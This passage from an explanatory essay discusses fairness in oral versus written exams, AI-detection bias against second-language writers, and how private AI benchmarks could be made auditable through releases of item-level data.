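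Translating or rewording a question in order to reuse it can change its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers in English with their answers in other languages, after adjusting for the models' overall ability. On average, 48 per cent of the questions tested from a multilingual set of maths problems were significantly easier or harder than in English, as were 32 per cent of those from the general-knowledge test MMLU. Smaller changes can matter too. When Peh and colleagues added six facts to a task to fill gaps in its materials, the model made its usual mistake in four in ten runs, down from nine in ten.

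### Who finds the new format harder?

Woodworth and colleagues consider live questioning harder to fake with AI than drafts and logs, but warn that it can be less accessible. They don't measure how many marks students lose as a result. Most of the New York University students who took an oral exam conducted by AI found it more stressful than a written one, but that doesn't show whether the stress lowered their marks.

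Marks alone can also mislead. Dawson and colleagues cite a study in which students scored lower in online exams when they were supervised remotely than when they were unsupervised. The usual explanation is that supervision deterred cheating, but anxiety or technical trouble would also lower marks.

Differential item functioning can help if one question has confusing wording, but it may miss a burden that affects the whole test. If a student with a stammer loses marks on every question because they have to speak aloud, their matching score falls too, and no single question stands out. A better check is to have the same students take equivalent oral and written exams, with a random half taking the oral one first. Suppose second-language students average 62 in writing and 56 aloud, while other students average 64 and 63. The oral exam then lowers second-language students' average by five points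 more than it lowers the other students' average.

Even this result wouldn't show which exam was fairer. Trainee doctors have to explain things to patients, so fluent speech may be part of what their exam should measure, but it matters less for statisticians. The written exam may also disadvantage other students, such as those with dyslexia. Peh and colleagues acknowledge that their follow-up questions, which check whether candidates understand their own work, may favour fluent readers and writers.

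When a test format burdens some students more than others, Woodworth and colleagues would first redesign the task. If AI help is the real threat, they would then tighten the limits on it or ask for better evidence of who did the work. Next, they would make adjustments for individual students and, as a last resort, give the result less weight. Ransome warns in *What generative AI reveals about assessment reform in higher education* that simply replacing essays with oral presentations can reproduce the old problems.

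Keeping the old essay and checking it for AI can also disadvantage some students. Some detectors have wrongly flagged second-language writers more often than others. Dawson and colleagues note that an international student can lose a visa over repeated cheating, a penalty domestic students don't face. Critics have also called remote supervision racist and ableist. An essay written at home with AI may favour students who can pay for a better model.

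The fair comparison is therefore between the new format and what the university would otherwise do. One advantage of the new format is that students know about it beforehand, so a student with a stammer can ask for a different exam. Students can't ask in advance for protection from a false accusation.

### Trusting a test that outsiders cannot see

Keeping a test private protects its questions but makes it hard for outsiders to check them. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, so anyone could look for faults like those OpenAI found. If a benchmark is private, only its owner and a few chosen partners can look for such faults, and the owner may have a commercial interest in the results. Peh and colleagues, for example, publish their method and overall figures but not the questions or transcripts. This is normal for secure exams, but it means readers have to trust a company's account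 of its own product.

Owners of private tests could at least publish each model's result on each question, identifying the questions by number and keeping their text private. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that these results let researchers check how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. If weak models get question 17 right 80 per cent of the time and strong ones only 20 per cent, the answer key may be wrong.

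A table of numbers can't show that a test of medical judgement contains questions about medical judgement. Somebody independent has to read the questions, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The test's owner can also publish old questions after retiring them, so that everyone can check past results. Publishing them all would leave no unpublished questions to link old versions of the test to later ones, so the owner should hold back enough to reuse and let the independent reader inspect those.
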